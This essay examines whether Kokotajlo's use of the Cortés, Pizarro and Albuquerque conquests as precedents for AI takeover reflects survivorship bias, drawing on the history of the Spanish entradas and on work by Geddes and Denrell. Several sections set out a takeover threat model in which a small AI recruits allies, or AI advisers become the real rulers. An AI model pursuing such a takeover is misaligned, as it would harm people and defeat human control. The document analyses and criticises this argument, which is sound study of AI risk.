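# Failed Spanish expeditions and survivorship bias in the argument from Cortés and Pizarro

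## What an entrada was, and why Cortés and Pizarro are cited

Between 1519 and 1521 Hernán Cortés, a Spanish settler from Cuba, defeated the Aztec empire of central Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards and a far larger number of indigenous allies. Starting in 1532, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire of the Andes with even fewer Spaniards. These were the two largest empires in the Americas, and Hennessy (1993) remarked in a lecture to the British Academy that the conquest becomes more puzzling the more people write about it. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have since cited the two conquests as evidence about what a small force with modest advantages can do to a much larger society.

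Many other Spanish commanders led similar bands into the Americas in the same decades, and many of them came home with nothing or never came home. Whether Cortés and Pizarro are fair evidence depends partly on how their expeditions compare with the rest, and therefore on what kind of expedition an entrada was.

### How an entrada worked

An entrada, literally an "entry", was an armed expedition into territory not under Spanish rule, meant to explore, plunder, conquer or settle it. It was a business venture, and the king's army had no part in it. Torró, in *Partners-in-arms. Medieval military associations*, traces its organisation to the raids that Castilian townsmen made into Muslim Spain from the twelfth century. The raiders formed a company and divided the booty in fixed proportions. When Andalusian towns later raided the North African coast, sometimes with about 500 men, a horseman received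 three shares, a crossbowman one and a half and a foot soldier one. Torró thinks these companies changed less when they crossed the Atlantic than most historians assume, though outside investors took on a larger role.

The Crown gave permission through a capitulación, a royal contract that licensed a commander to conquer or settle a region, usually at private expense. Vallen (2023) explains in *The Discoverer* that the contract gave the commander a temporary monopoly over a stated area, so that no rival could get there first while he was fitting out his ships, and listed the offices, titles and tax reductions he would receive if he succeeded. In return, he acknowledged the king's rule over whatever he conquered and set aside a share of the proceeds. Pizarro's contract, signed in 1529, made him governor for life of 200 leagues of coast that he had not yet conquered.

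The contractor paid for everything, and Diego Fernández Sotelo (1989), in *El sistema de capitulaciones en el descubrimiento y conquista del nuevo mundo*, notes that the treasury did not spend a single maravedí, a small coin. In 1573 Philip II made this the law, forbidding his officials to fund new discoveries without his special authority because, he said, men who explored at the king's expense spent a great deal and tried harder to profit from his treasury than to finish the job. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who had once held such a contract himself, thought the saving was ruinous, because the contractors recovered their outlay by robbing the people they conquered. He wished that every discovery had cost the kings so much that they had to go without food for days. He also pointed out that the 20,000 or 30,000 ducats such a man offered to spend were plunder from an earlier conquest.

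In practice a commander often set out first and asked the king afterwards. Kicza (1992), in *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*, describes the usual sequence. The governor of an existing colony authorised the expedition and sometimes put money into it. If the men found a rich country, they disowned the governor, founded a town, had its council declare them independent of him, and sent an agent to Spain for the king's approval. The king usually gave it because he could do little else. Cortés followed this course. He sailed in November 1518 without authority, and his men founded Veracruz the next year to free themselves from Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. The arrangement rewarded successful expeditions whether or not they were licensed, and the Crown lost very little when one failed.

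An entrada cost its commander a great deal, and he usually set out in debt. He sold or mortgaged his property in the colony and borrowed the rest from merchants and officials. These lenders and the king, who took a fifth of all gains, were paid before anyone else. *Más una cuestión de análisis que de opinión* (Martínez Saldaña, 2021) examines the accounts for Cortés, which are unusually full. Cortés borrowed 4,000 gold pesos in cash and another 4,000 in goods from a group of merchants, against his estate and the indigenous labourers attached to it. To get the command, he had made a secret partnership with the governor's secretary, Andrés de Duero, and the royal accountant in Cuba, Amador de Lares, and had pledged them two thirds of his future gains. His total debt is uncertain. In 1520 he claimed to have spent about 20,000 pesos, three quarters of it borrowed, but in 1529 he lowered the figure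 to 12,000, half of it borrowed.

Once in Mexico, Cortés claimed a fifth of the plunder left after the king took his fifth. Out of every 100 pesos, 20 went to the king and 16 to Cortés, who owed nearly 11 of those 16 to his two partners. Duero crossed to Mexico in 1520 and asked for his money.

The men worked mostly for shares as well. Kicza gives the normal terms as one share for a well-equipped man and two for a man with a horse. A merchant who supplied weapons received half a share, and a colonist who stayed home could earn a full share by sending a horse. Many recruits bought their food and gear on credit, so a failed entrada could ruin them as well as the investors. A partner also had to be present when the company made its gains. According to the magazine Financial History (2016), Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro was in Panama collecting men and supplies when Pizarro captured the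 Inca ruler, and Almagro received a pittance of the treasure. The quarrel that followed eventually led to both men's deaths.

By Kicza's figures, most expeditions had 250 to 500 men and seldom more than twenty horsemen. The men had no military ranks and no serious training. Kicza, drawing on group biographies of several expeditions, finds that few had fought in Spain or Italy beforehand. The men who captured the Inca ruler, for example, included twelve clerks, thirteen merchants and nineteen artisans. Cartwright's *Conquistador* says the men had often fought in Europe, but Kicza's evidence is better. The men carried swords, pikes, crossbows and only a few arquebuses, which were slow, heavy guns. They preferred to fight at close quarters, where steel gave them the greatest advantage. Their standard plan was to seize the local ruler and govern through him, and Spaniards had followed it in the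 Canary Islands and the Caribbean before Cortés tried it in Mexico.

This arrangement was bound to produce many attempts. When an expedition ended, its company dissolved and the men were free to join another. Those who had won land and labourers settled down, while the men who had lost out in the division, together with newcomers from Spain, made up the next entrada. By the middle of the century, colonial authorities were regularly approving expeditions to get rid of surplus men. Torró gives the example of the 1560 search for El Dorado, which served to keep poor and discontented troops away from Peru.

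The entradas were a long series of separate private ventures that no one coordinated. Men with similar backgrounds, weapons and plans went against one people after another. This is about as close as the sixteenth century comes to a repeated experiment, though a badly controlled one, because the peoples differed enormously and later commanders had heard how earlier ones fared.

### Mexico and Peru

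*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is the essay that applies the two conquests most directly to AI. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and refers readers to encyclopaedia articles for the full stories, so his troop numbers are best read as round figures.

In April 1519 Cortés landed on the Mexican coast with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He fought some peoples on the way inland and allied with others, reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor Montezuma hostage. In May 1520 he had to hurry back to the coast to face Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent after him with a force about twice the size of his own. Cortés beat Narváez and took the survivors into his army. That army was nearly destroyed when the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards and besieged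 them in the palace. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out of the city with heavy losses. Montezuma was dead by then, and who was responsible is still disputed. The expedition lost so many papers in the flight that Cortés had to assemble new proof of his expenses that October. The remaining Spaniards took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors when the final assault began in May 1521. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and took control of the whole region, and Cortés became its first governor.

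Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532. That November, at the town of Cajamarca, his 168 men ambushed the retinue of the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, and took him prisoner. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro gave orders through him for some months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some of the Inca generals. Kokotajlo doesn't say how many allies Pizarro had, so there is no ratio for Peru to compare with the one for Mexico. The Spaniards went on ruling through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and raised a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco for about a year, but could not take it. The conquerors also fought a civil war among themselves, and Pizarro was assassinated in 1541. Spanish control of the region was not complete until 1572.

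### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Kokotajlo argues that if a few hundred men with somewhat better technology and somewhat more cunning could do this, an AI system might not need godlike powers to do something comparable. He has in mind an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against people's will.

Two famous victories may be a poor sample, however. Survivorship bias is the error of judging all attempts by the ones people remember because they succeeded. For example, the badly built houses in an old town fell down long ago. A visitor who admires the remaining stone houses might conclude that masons were more skilled three hundred years ago. He could be right, but he cannot tell from those houses how many others fell down.

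People make the same mistake with Cortés's own career when they cite only Mexico, because they leave out much of his record. Between 1527 and 1536 he sent one expedition after another into the Pacific, and in 1535 he founded a colony in Baja California. By then he had more experience and capital than almost any competitor, and he had held a royal contract since 1529. Vallen judges that none of these ventures succeeded. They found no empire to attack, however, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a small force meets a large state.

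How much survivorship bias matters depends on what the precedent is meant to prove. One genuine case establishes the possibility claim, that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes take over a much larger society, and failures elsewhere don't refute it. Testing the reliability claim, that such advantages usually suffice for a takeover, requires the base rate, meaning the share of all comparable attempts that succeeded. Two victories would give a success rate of 67 per cent if there had been three comparable attempts, but 5 per cent if there had been forty, and studying Cortés and Pizarro further would not reveal which rate was right.

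Kokotajlo concludes only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", so a list of failed entradas does not refute him. A critic can still deny that Cortés and Pizarro won with small forces, since an army with eighty local warriors to every Spaniard does not appear to be small.

The failed expeditions help show how reliably a small force succeeds, which matters to anyone deciding how much to fear an AI takeover. A small force might succeed once in fifty attempts or once in three. Either rate would support the claim that such a force can win, but the two call for quite different degrees of alarm.

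## The case that the conquests show a pattern and not luck

Kokotajlo wrote his essay in February 2020 to oppose the view that nobody can take over the world without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. An AI system would probably start out in one laboratory with very little money and no army, so on this view it could win only with a godlike advantage in intelligence or technology, or by growing much faster than everyone else for a while. He had heard versions of this from several people he respected, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarised their position, such lopsided growth was unlikely because AI would improve in many places at once.

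If the view were right, it should hold for Mexico as well as for the whole world. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and that city ruled a much larger empire of vassal states.

### Three conquerors from one corner of Europe

Kokotajlo grants that a single great conqueror proves little, since Alexander or Genghis Khan may have been extraordinarily skilled, lucky, or both. But he finds it hard to believe that chance explains why three men from the same small region, in the same few years, each beat much larger powers.

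The third man is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander. In 1506, eight years after the first Europeans sailed round Africa into the Indian Ocean, Afonso helped his king plan to seize the ocean's strategic ports and shut everyone else out of the trade. Most of the world's trade then crossed that ocean. By Kokotajlo's account, Afonso had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and local allies who had quarrels of their own. Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, he had no help from plague or civil war, and he fought enemies who also had gunpowder, in several battles more of it than he did.

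Afonso is a weaker example in other ways. He received more reinforcements from home than the two Spaniards did, and he wanted only to hold ports, not to conquer the empires behind them. Portuguese ships, armour and cannon were also somewhat better than those of his opponents. Kokotajlo replies that ships alone can't explain the result, since Afonso often had to storm port cities or defend them on land. Even so, holding several ports was a smaller achievement than Cortés's conquest.

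None of the three had a weapon their enemies could not defend against. In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that an arquebus took two minutes to reload. Many of Cortés's men gave up their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Kokotajlo argues that equipment was not enough. He imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his weapons, trained them to use them expertly, and left. He doubts that these men would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. An exceptional commander might have made the difference, but he thinks it is too much to assume that one small region produced three commanders with such inborn talent at the same time.

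Kokotajlo concludes that the conquerors shared a skill in strategy and diplomacy gained from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. The peoples the conquerors attacked had never dealt with such visitors. Atahualpa's court seems not to have imagined that Pizarro would kidnap the emperor. Kokotajlo calls all this a non-expert's guess. Much of it depends on the imagined 500 warriors, and a reader who thinks they might have done rather well has little reason to accept the rest.

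In the talk, Kokotajlo offered an alternative to the view he was attacking, describing a military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. The conqueror beats rivals one at a time and offers himself as a better Schelling point than they are, meaning a choice that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, possibly including the beaten rival. On this account, Cortés's force still counts as small despite the huge allied army outside Tenochtitlan in 1521, because he landed without that army and took over by recruiting it.

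The model also explains why Kokotajlo thinks the conquests bear on AI. The conquerors started with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew very little about the places they invaded, and fought one another. An AI system might overcome the same handicaps without new physical technology, through better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence work and propaganda. He suggests picturing a war between two groups of people in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers become the real rulers by the end.

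### The charge of cherry-picking

Kokotajlo himself raised "I cherry-picked my case studies" as a possible explanation for the pattern across his three conquests, and rejected it. He pointed to the coincidence of time and place, and denied that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes". He argued that no other American empire was as big as the Aztecs' or the Incas', and that the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean to attack. He also believed that dozens of lesser conquerors from the same region and period had still been very successful.

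Kokotajlo then described in the talk how he had found his third case, Afonso, whom he had never heard of on the morning he began to write. He wanted another example and predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that similar things must have happened elsewhere at about that time. He found Afonso after searching for about 20 minutes.

This deserves some credit, since the prediction could have failed. But he was searching for a success, and he would have found Afonso in the same 20 minutes even if thirty Portuguese expeditions had ended in disaster for every one that succeeded like his. A fairer test would have been to choose the expeditions before finding out how they ended.

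Replying to a critic on 27 May 2020, he roughly guessed that there were one to two failed expeditions for each successful one. That implies a success rate of 33 to 50 per cent, which would be remarkable for bands of a few hundred men. He gave the conquistadors a score of "2/2" against the biggest empires.

A month later, an audience member at his talk asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. Kokotajlo thought that probably half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation "or something". He added that Cortés and Pizarro very nearly ended the same way. If those two were the only successes, six failures would make the success rate 25 per cent and twelve would make it 14 per cent. To reach 33 per cent, the lower end of his May guess, he would need three successes with six failures, or six with twelve. The two estimates are therefore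 compatible only if he counts some of the lesser conquerors as successes.

The score of "2/2" is weaker evidence than it sounds, even at face value. Two independent attempts would both succeed a quarter of the time if each had an even chance, and about one time in twenty if each had only a 22 per cent chance. The attempts were also not independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés's method. A single piece of luck, the discovery that seizing the ruler could work, may therefore explain both victories.

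### Occasionally or reliably

In the essay, Kokotajlo mostly claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", so it is less implausible than people think that a small AI could take over "in mildly favorable circumstances". Elsewhere he makes a much stronger claim, that "sometimes, a small group can reliably take over". This seems to mean that under some conditions a small group can expect to win.

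That is a claim about reliability under the right conditions, so it needs a base rate for expeditions that met them. If the condition is that the target was a large empire, the only rate he offers is two out of two.

In a comment soon after the essay appeared, he also admitted to "vague, conspiracy-theory-esque worries" that the conquistadors had all been lucky, and that an anthropic selection effect explained it. Such an effect arises when people could ask a question only in a world where certain things had already happened. Perhaps the people who now wonder about Cortés could exist only in a history shaped by his victory, however unlikely that victory was. He didn't develop the idea, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. Historians can correct ordinary survivorship bias by finding forgotten expeditions, but they can't observe alternative histories in which Cortés lost.

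### What he concluded after reading more

He had read only encyclopaedia articles when he wrote the essay. In May 2020 he began reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests, and before getting far he published predictions about what he would find, with his confidence in each.

Several predictions concerned disease, because readers had objected that smallpox and other Old World illnesses were mostly responsible for the conquests. He was 80 per cent confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the epidemic. After finishing the book, he thought the chance was certainly above 10 per cent and possibly above 50, because Cortés had effectively ruled through Montezuma for several months before the disease arrived. He was 90 per cent confident that Pizarro had modelled his strategy on Cortés's, and found that Pizarro had even interviewed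 Cortés beforehand. He also found that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

The prediction most central to his explanation did less well. He had put a 65 per cent probability on the Aztecs being at some disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and he marked the result "unclear" because he could not tell how unreasonable their mistakes were at the time. He had also underestimated how good Aztec intelligence about the Spaniards was. The book did support his view of military matters. The Aztecs did not at first appreciate what cavalry and cannon could do, and they learned fairly quickly, but by losing battles. He marked his own answers to loosely worded questions, relying mostly on one old book, so the exercise is stronger evidence that he acted in good faith than that his conclusions are true.

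On disease, Kokotajlo replied that it played no part in Afonso's success and could not have reduced the strength of the American empires by more than about 90 per cent. If a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size, a tenfold reduction still leaves a region 1,000 times its size. This assumes that a society which loses nine tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its power, but it might keep much less if its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo later added a caveat limiting the essay's lesson to times of "chaos & disruption", but after reading three long histories he withdrew it and declared his original claims correct. He conceded a smaller point in a later note, saying he was no longer sure that the Spaniards had broken treaties with their Mexican allies.

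In December 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that he still endorsed the essay and that it had held up very well against the histories. He said many people he respected still seemed to think that a hostile AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, though he thought he had made some progress against that belief. When he collected his historical essays in a series, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, he listed this one among the three to read first. *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario that he co-wrote, links to the essay.

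### Lakeman's case for skill

In 2025 he also recommended an essay on Peru by the blogger Matt Lakeman, calling it excellent. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman 2025) retells the story mainly from a popular history by Kim MacQuarrie. Lakeman argues that Cortés and the Pizarro brothers made hundreds of decisions that could have killed them and won dozens of fights and negotiations, and that nobody is lucky that many times in a row.

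His account gives some figures for the allies in Peru, which the 2020 essay lacked. When Manco Inca besieged Cuzco, 196 Spaniards and about 500 native allies held it against an army estimated at 100,000 to 200,000. Fewer than ten Spaniards died there. At Lima, 100 Spaniards and several thousand allied warriors beat off about 50,000 men. If these numbers are anywhere near right, the Spaniards at Cuzco did not need eighty local warriors each. However, frightened men in a besieged city do not count the enemy reliably, and the Spaniards' advantage had limits. During the same rebellion, the Inca general Quizo Yupanqui trapped one relief column after another in the mountain passes, sometimes by rolling boulders onto it, and wiped out about a third of all the Spanish soldiers in Peru.

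How strongly a long run of victories counts against luck depends on how risky each fight was. A commander with an even chance in each fight would win twenty in a row about once in a million times, and there were far fewer than a million expeditions. But if steel and horses gave the Spaniards a 95 per cent chance in each fight, an ordinary commander would win twenty in a row more than a third of the time. The run of victories shows that the Spaniards had a large advantage on the battlefield, but it is weaker evidence of their leaders' talent.

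Lakeman thinks the leaders mattered enormously. If each conquest were rerun 1,000 times with small changes, he would expect Cortés and Pizarro to win about 500 times each, and average commanders of their day perhaps 100. He admits that he made these numbers up. As evidence, he lists conquistadors who failed, but the list carelessly names Juan Ponce de León, who died in 1521, as one of Pizarro's lieutenants in Peru.

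Lakeman's argument fits poorly with the Kokotajlo essay it is meant to support. Lakeman calls the technological gap between the two sides vast, but Kokotajlo's argument needs it to be modest. Lakeman also gives much of the credit to two exceptional men, an explanation Kokotajlo had ruled out as too great a coincidence. And in Lakeman's invented figures, an average commander loses nine times in ten. Cortés and Pizarro could then have been skilful, and not especially lucky, while most men who tried the same thing failed.

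### The argument at its strongest

The best version of the argument allows that some expeditions failed and that the Spaniards could be beaten. Within fifteen years, small private Spanish companies brought down the two largest states in the Americas. In the same generation, the Portuguese seized the key ports of the Indian Ocean from enemies who had cannon. The Spanish conquerors did not know the country and often fought each other, and most of their manpower in Mexico came from allies they recruited after they arrived. A shared advantage in arms and experience would easily explain why these victories came so close together, which would be odd if each were a separate stroke of luck. If that advantage was modest, a rival with a similar one would be dangerous long before it became more powerful than everyone else.

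The argument's weak point is that the attempts were also close together. Spaniards and Portuguese launched a great many expeditions in those decades, so they could have had most of the successes by luck. The argument therefore depends heavily on Kokotajlo's denial that there were many failures. If he is right that one or two expeditions failed for each that succeeded, luck is a poor explanation, but if the figure was closer to twenty, the Spaniards may have conquered two empires partly because they tried so often.

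## The case that the famous conquests are a biased sample

In May 2020 one of Kokotajlo's readers, commenting as andkat, brought up Juan Ponce de León, whose attempt to settle Florida failed in 1521, and asked for a catalogue of every armed expedition. To give a success rate, such a catalogue would have to include every expedition that set out, whatever its outcome. Kokotajlo guessed that same month, without such a list, that there were one or two failures for each success.

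*So you think you have a historical analogy?* (2019), a reading list on history and anthropology from Metaphor Hacker, starts from the observation that most people still see history as the nineteenth century did, as a straight line from the savage to the civilised with themselves at the end. People who see it that way have little reason to study the losers. The blogger made a related complaint in reply to predictions Kokotajlo had published about his reading, urging him to look at "not just where they [the Spanish and Portuguese] succeeded but also where they failed". The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who were more fragmented and therefore more resilient, than against the Aztecs and Incas, whose empires were fairly new and widely hated. The Portuguese achieved little of note in Japan and less in China, and in India they became one minor power among many.

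Some of these examples are better than others. The Maya fought Spanish invaders for a long time, so they belong in any count of attempted conquests. But Portugal never sent an army to conquer Japan, so Japan doesn't count as a failed conquest. The blogger also denied that the Spaniards had conquered the Americas in those decades, since most of the inhabitants came under their control much later. Kokotajlo answered that a people has been conquered once it has lost its last realistic chance to throw the invaders out. That definition seems right for his purpose, but it doesn't address the complaint about failures.

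Matthew Barnett, who had also argued that disease accounted for most of the conquerors' success, distinguished two claims that the essay tends to conflate. The possibility claim is that a modest advantage "can" bring a small force to power, and the reliability claim is that such an advantage is "often sufficient". The charge of survivorship bias applies almost entirely to the reliability claim.

### Selecting on the outcome

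Political scientists call the mistake suspected here "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains it with seven imaginary countries, A to G, of which A and B have grown the fastest. A researcher studies only A and B, finds that they share some feature X, and concludes that X made them grow. Further study of those two countries can't settle whether this is right, because the answer also depends on the other five. If they lack X, the conclusion is plausible, but if they have it too, X probably had little to do with the growth.

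Geddes then tests a claim from her own field, that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow. Several scholars had drawn this conclusion from studies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown very fast under governments that repressed labour. They had sensible explanations, such as the need to attract foreign investors. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and struck reasonably often, to 4, where the government banned or wholly controlled unions or workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with each country's growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. In the full sample, repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The five countries did repress labour, but so did many countries that had stagnated.

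Spanish expeditions could have steel, horses and experienced men and still lose badly. Cortés and Pizarro had all three, which could help explain their victories, but most entradas carried much the same weapons, and the later ones had plenty of veterans. Even in Peru, Manco Inca's forces wiped out relief columns in the mountain passes, although the columns had the advantage of steel. The weapons may still have helped, but a reader who knew only the two victories could not tell whether expeditions with these advantages usually won or lost.

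Kokotajlo can answer that Mexico and Peru stand out for their size as well as their outcomes, but Geddes's test shows why this may not be enough. When she restricted her sample to East Asia, the share of variation in growth accounted for by repression rose to 56 per cent. A specialist on the region would have chosen those countries for their location, but this came close to choosing them for their growth, because East Asian economies had grown by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa.

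The size of an empire may bias the sample in the same way. A large empire had a single ruler whom the Spaniards could seize, a tribute system they could take over, and subject peoples who wanted an ally against the capital. If these things made it easier to conquer than scattered independent towns, then two victories out of two are good evidence only about large empires. Someone who asks only about centralised empires can reasonably leave the towns out, but this wouldn't support conclusions about small forces in general.

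Geddes thinks a rough test is still worth having when a proper one is very hard to carry out. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that military threats from abroad help set off revolutions. Nobody could examine every country since 1789, so Geddes took nine Latin American countries that had the kind of landowners and villages Skocpol's theory requires, and looked at the twenty years after each lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. She found seven such defeats without a revolution and two revolutions without such a defeat. Only Bolivia, which was defeated in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory. She admits that the sample was not random and that her measure of threat was crude. A catalogue of entradas would have the same faults, but it would still be a much better test than Cortés and Pizarro alone.

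Looking only at winners can also make a risky practice look like a good one. Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisational behaviour, made this argument about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Firms that fail disappear, and the business press writes mostly about successful ones. Denrell shows that a risky practice may then seem to improve performance even if it made no difference across all the firms that tried it.

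Survivorship bias could easily distort our view of conquerors. Suppose a hundred commanders play safe and each brings home a small profit. Another hundred gamble everything. Ten of them win a kingdom and the other ninety are ruined. Later generations read only about the ten and notice that every great conqueror was a gambler. They can't tell from those ten lives that nine in ten gamblers were ruined.

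Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought a person would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad project costs far more when its leader refuses to give up and keeps persuading others to pay for it. Cortés persuaded merchants to lend him thousands of pesos and defeated men to march back to Tenochtitlan. If he had died on the causeway in June 1520, his persuasiveness would now help explain why so many people died with him.

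Denrell adds that missing data are only about half the problem. Even when people know as much about a failure as about a success, they call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. The economist Arnold Kling makes a similar point about war in *The West was lucky to win*, writing that people look back and see correct decisions in whatever the winner did and mistakes in whatever the loser did. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's explanation from strategic and diplomatic skill, because seizing a ruler in the middle of his own capital looks brilliant when it succeeds. To measure skill fairly, a historian would have to judge commanders' plans without knowing which had succeeded, and hardly anyone can read about Cortés without already knowing that he won.

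The conquistadors are in one respect easier to study than failed companies, because many of their failures are on record. Survivors of several disastrous entradas wrote about what happened. The bias lies largely in which expeditions later writers choose to cite, so they can correct it by citing the failures too.

### What two successes are worth

Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing failures matter. Suppose small expeditions succeed either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and that Cortés and Pizarro made the only two attempts. The chance that both would succeed is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, at the higher rate and 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, at the lower. Two successes are therefore sixteen times as likely at the higher rate, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 94 per cent confident in the higher one.

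Now suppose that commanders made twenty attempts and that we have heard only of the successes. We then know only that at least two of the twenty succeeded. At a success rate of 80 per cent, this was practically certain. At 20 per cent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 0.01, and the chance of exactly one success is about 0.06, which leaves a chance of 0.93 that two or more succeed. The evidence therefore favours the higher rate by only 1 to 0.93, and the person with no preference moves from 50 per cent confidence in that rate to 52.

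The evidence weakens quickly as the number of attempts rises:

| Attempts | Chance of two or more successes if the rate is 80% | Chance if the rate is 20% | Odds in favour of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.07 to 1 |

Even three forgotten expeditions would take away most of the force of the two famous ones.

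Knowing how the other expeditions ended would make the evidence strong again, though it might favour the lower success rate. In a full record, each success multiplies the odds of the 80 per cent rate over the 20 per cent rate by four, and each failure divides them by four. Ten successes and ten failures would leave the odds unchanged. Three successes and six failures, the ratio at the more pessimistic end of Kokotajlo's own guess, would favour the 20 per cent rate by 64 to 1, although a rate of one in three would fit better than either.

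The example simplifies the history. It gives every expedition the same chance of success, whether it attacked an empire or explored a swamp, and it treats the attempts as independent, which those of Cortés and Pizarro were not. It also assumes that all twenty are comparable. Someone who counts only attacks on large empires, as Kokotajlo does, can reply that there were only two attempts and return to odds of 16 to 1. The calculation cannot settle this disagreement between Kokotajlo and andkat, because the list of comparable cases is one of its inputs.

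### Historians on failure and selection

Two books often come up in this dispute, though neither makes quite the same objection as andkat. One is J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019), which Metaphor Hacker recommended to Kokotajlo as the most forceful case against the usual account of European conquest. Sharman does stress European defeats. According to Times Higher Education's review, Europeans lost to the Ottomans more often than they won, and the familiar story of guns and empire is true only of the period from about 1800 to 1950.

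His subject, however, is the rise of the West over several centuries and four continents. The wars against the Ottomans were between large states, so they are weak evidence about how often a private company of a few hundred men could bring down an empire. Part of his argument even helps Kokotajlo. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman attacks the theory that constant war at home gave Europeans the guns, tactics and strong states with which they conquered other continents. He finds that the features that defined this revolution in Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas. If so, the conquistadors' advantages really were modest, as Kokotajlo's argument requires, and their victories are harder to explain.

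Sharman also asks where the story should stop. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* quotes his view that "Europeans didn't win in the end", because their empires fell. Geddes treats the choice of a final date as another way of selecting on the outcome. She gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His study of Chile ended in 1961, after two years in which prices had risen by only 5 and 10 per cent. Inflation then climbed again, and those two years turned out to be exceptional.

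The choice of end date certainly affects whether a conquest counts as a success. A chronicler who stopped writing the morning after Cortés fled Tenochtitlan would have recorded him as another commander who overreached. But Sharman's final date is too late to weaken Kokotajlo's argument. Spain's loss of Mexico in 1821 did not help the people it had conquered in 1521. Three centuries is long enough if the question is whether a small force can take power and keep it for as long as anyone alive at the time would care about.

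The other book is *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) by Matthew Restall. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, groups the myths by whether they concern who the conquistadors were, how complete the conquest was, or the supposed superiority of Spanish society. None of the seven concerns the share of expeditions that failed. Restall mostly criticizes what writers leave out when they describe the successes. He argues that they put a few great men at the centre and leave out the Africans and the far more numerous indigenous people who fought alongside them. They also describe the conquest as finished when it was still going on at the end of the century.

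Dyck goes further and calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. He says scholars have asked it for most of five hundred years because they followed the conquistadors' own sensational accounts. A conquistador who wanted a reward from the king had good reason to understate the size of his own band and exaggerate the enemy's, so the Spanish force may seem small partly because of who told the story. This is another kind of selection and a serious worry about the precedent, but a complete list of failed expeditions would not remove it, because it concerns what happened in Mexico and Peru themselves.

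The newer historians whom Dyck reviews come closer to andkat's objection in their choice of subject. They study regions that Mexico and Peru long overshadowed, and the eight books in his essay include one on a German colony in Venezuela and another on Pedro de Alvarado's elusive conquest of Peru. One of the eight, Stefan Rinke's history of the fall of Tenochtitlan, describes Cortés as a "typical representative" of the minor gentry who went to the Americas to make their way. Lakeman, who thinks Cortés was extraordinary, would have to reject this. If Rinke is right, nothing about Cortés beforehand set him apart from the other typical men, so their fates are the evidence one should want.

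### What the objection leaves standing

None of this weakens the possibility claim, which needs only one true case. Critics can attack it only by denying that Cortés's conquest was such a case. Restall gives them some support in the afterword to the 2021 edition, where he regrets having written of "native allies" because in many cases the local leaders sought out the Spaniards for their own purposes. On that reading, Tlaxcala used Cortés to destroy an old enemy. But whoever first proposed the alliance, the Spaniards ended up governing Mexico, and Kokotajlo is worried about this kind of partner, one that starts out useful and ends up in charge.

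Critics can also overstate the problem of selection bias. Geddes says that a pattern found in a biased sample may still hold for the whole population, though we cannot assume it does. She thinks studies of a few striking cases are ideal for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes that nobody had considered, but they cannot test the theories they suggest. Kokotajlo made a similar point himself when he called his cases suggestive and denied that they proved anything about AI.

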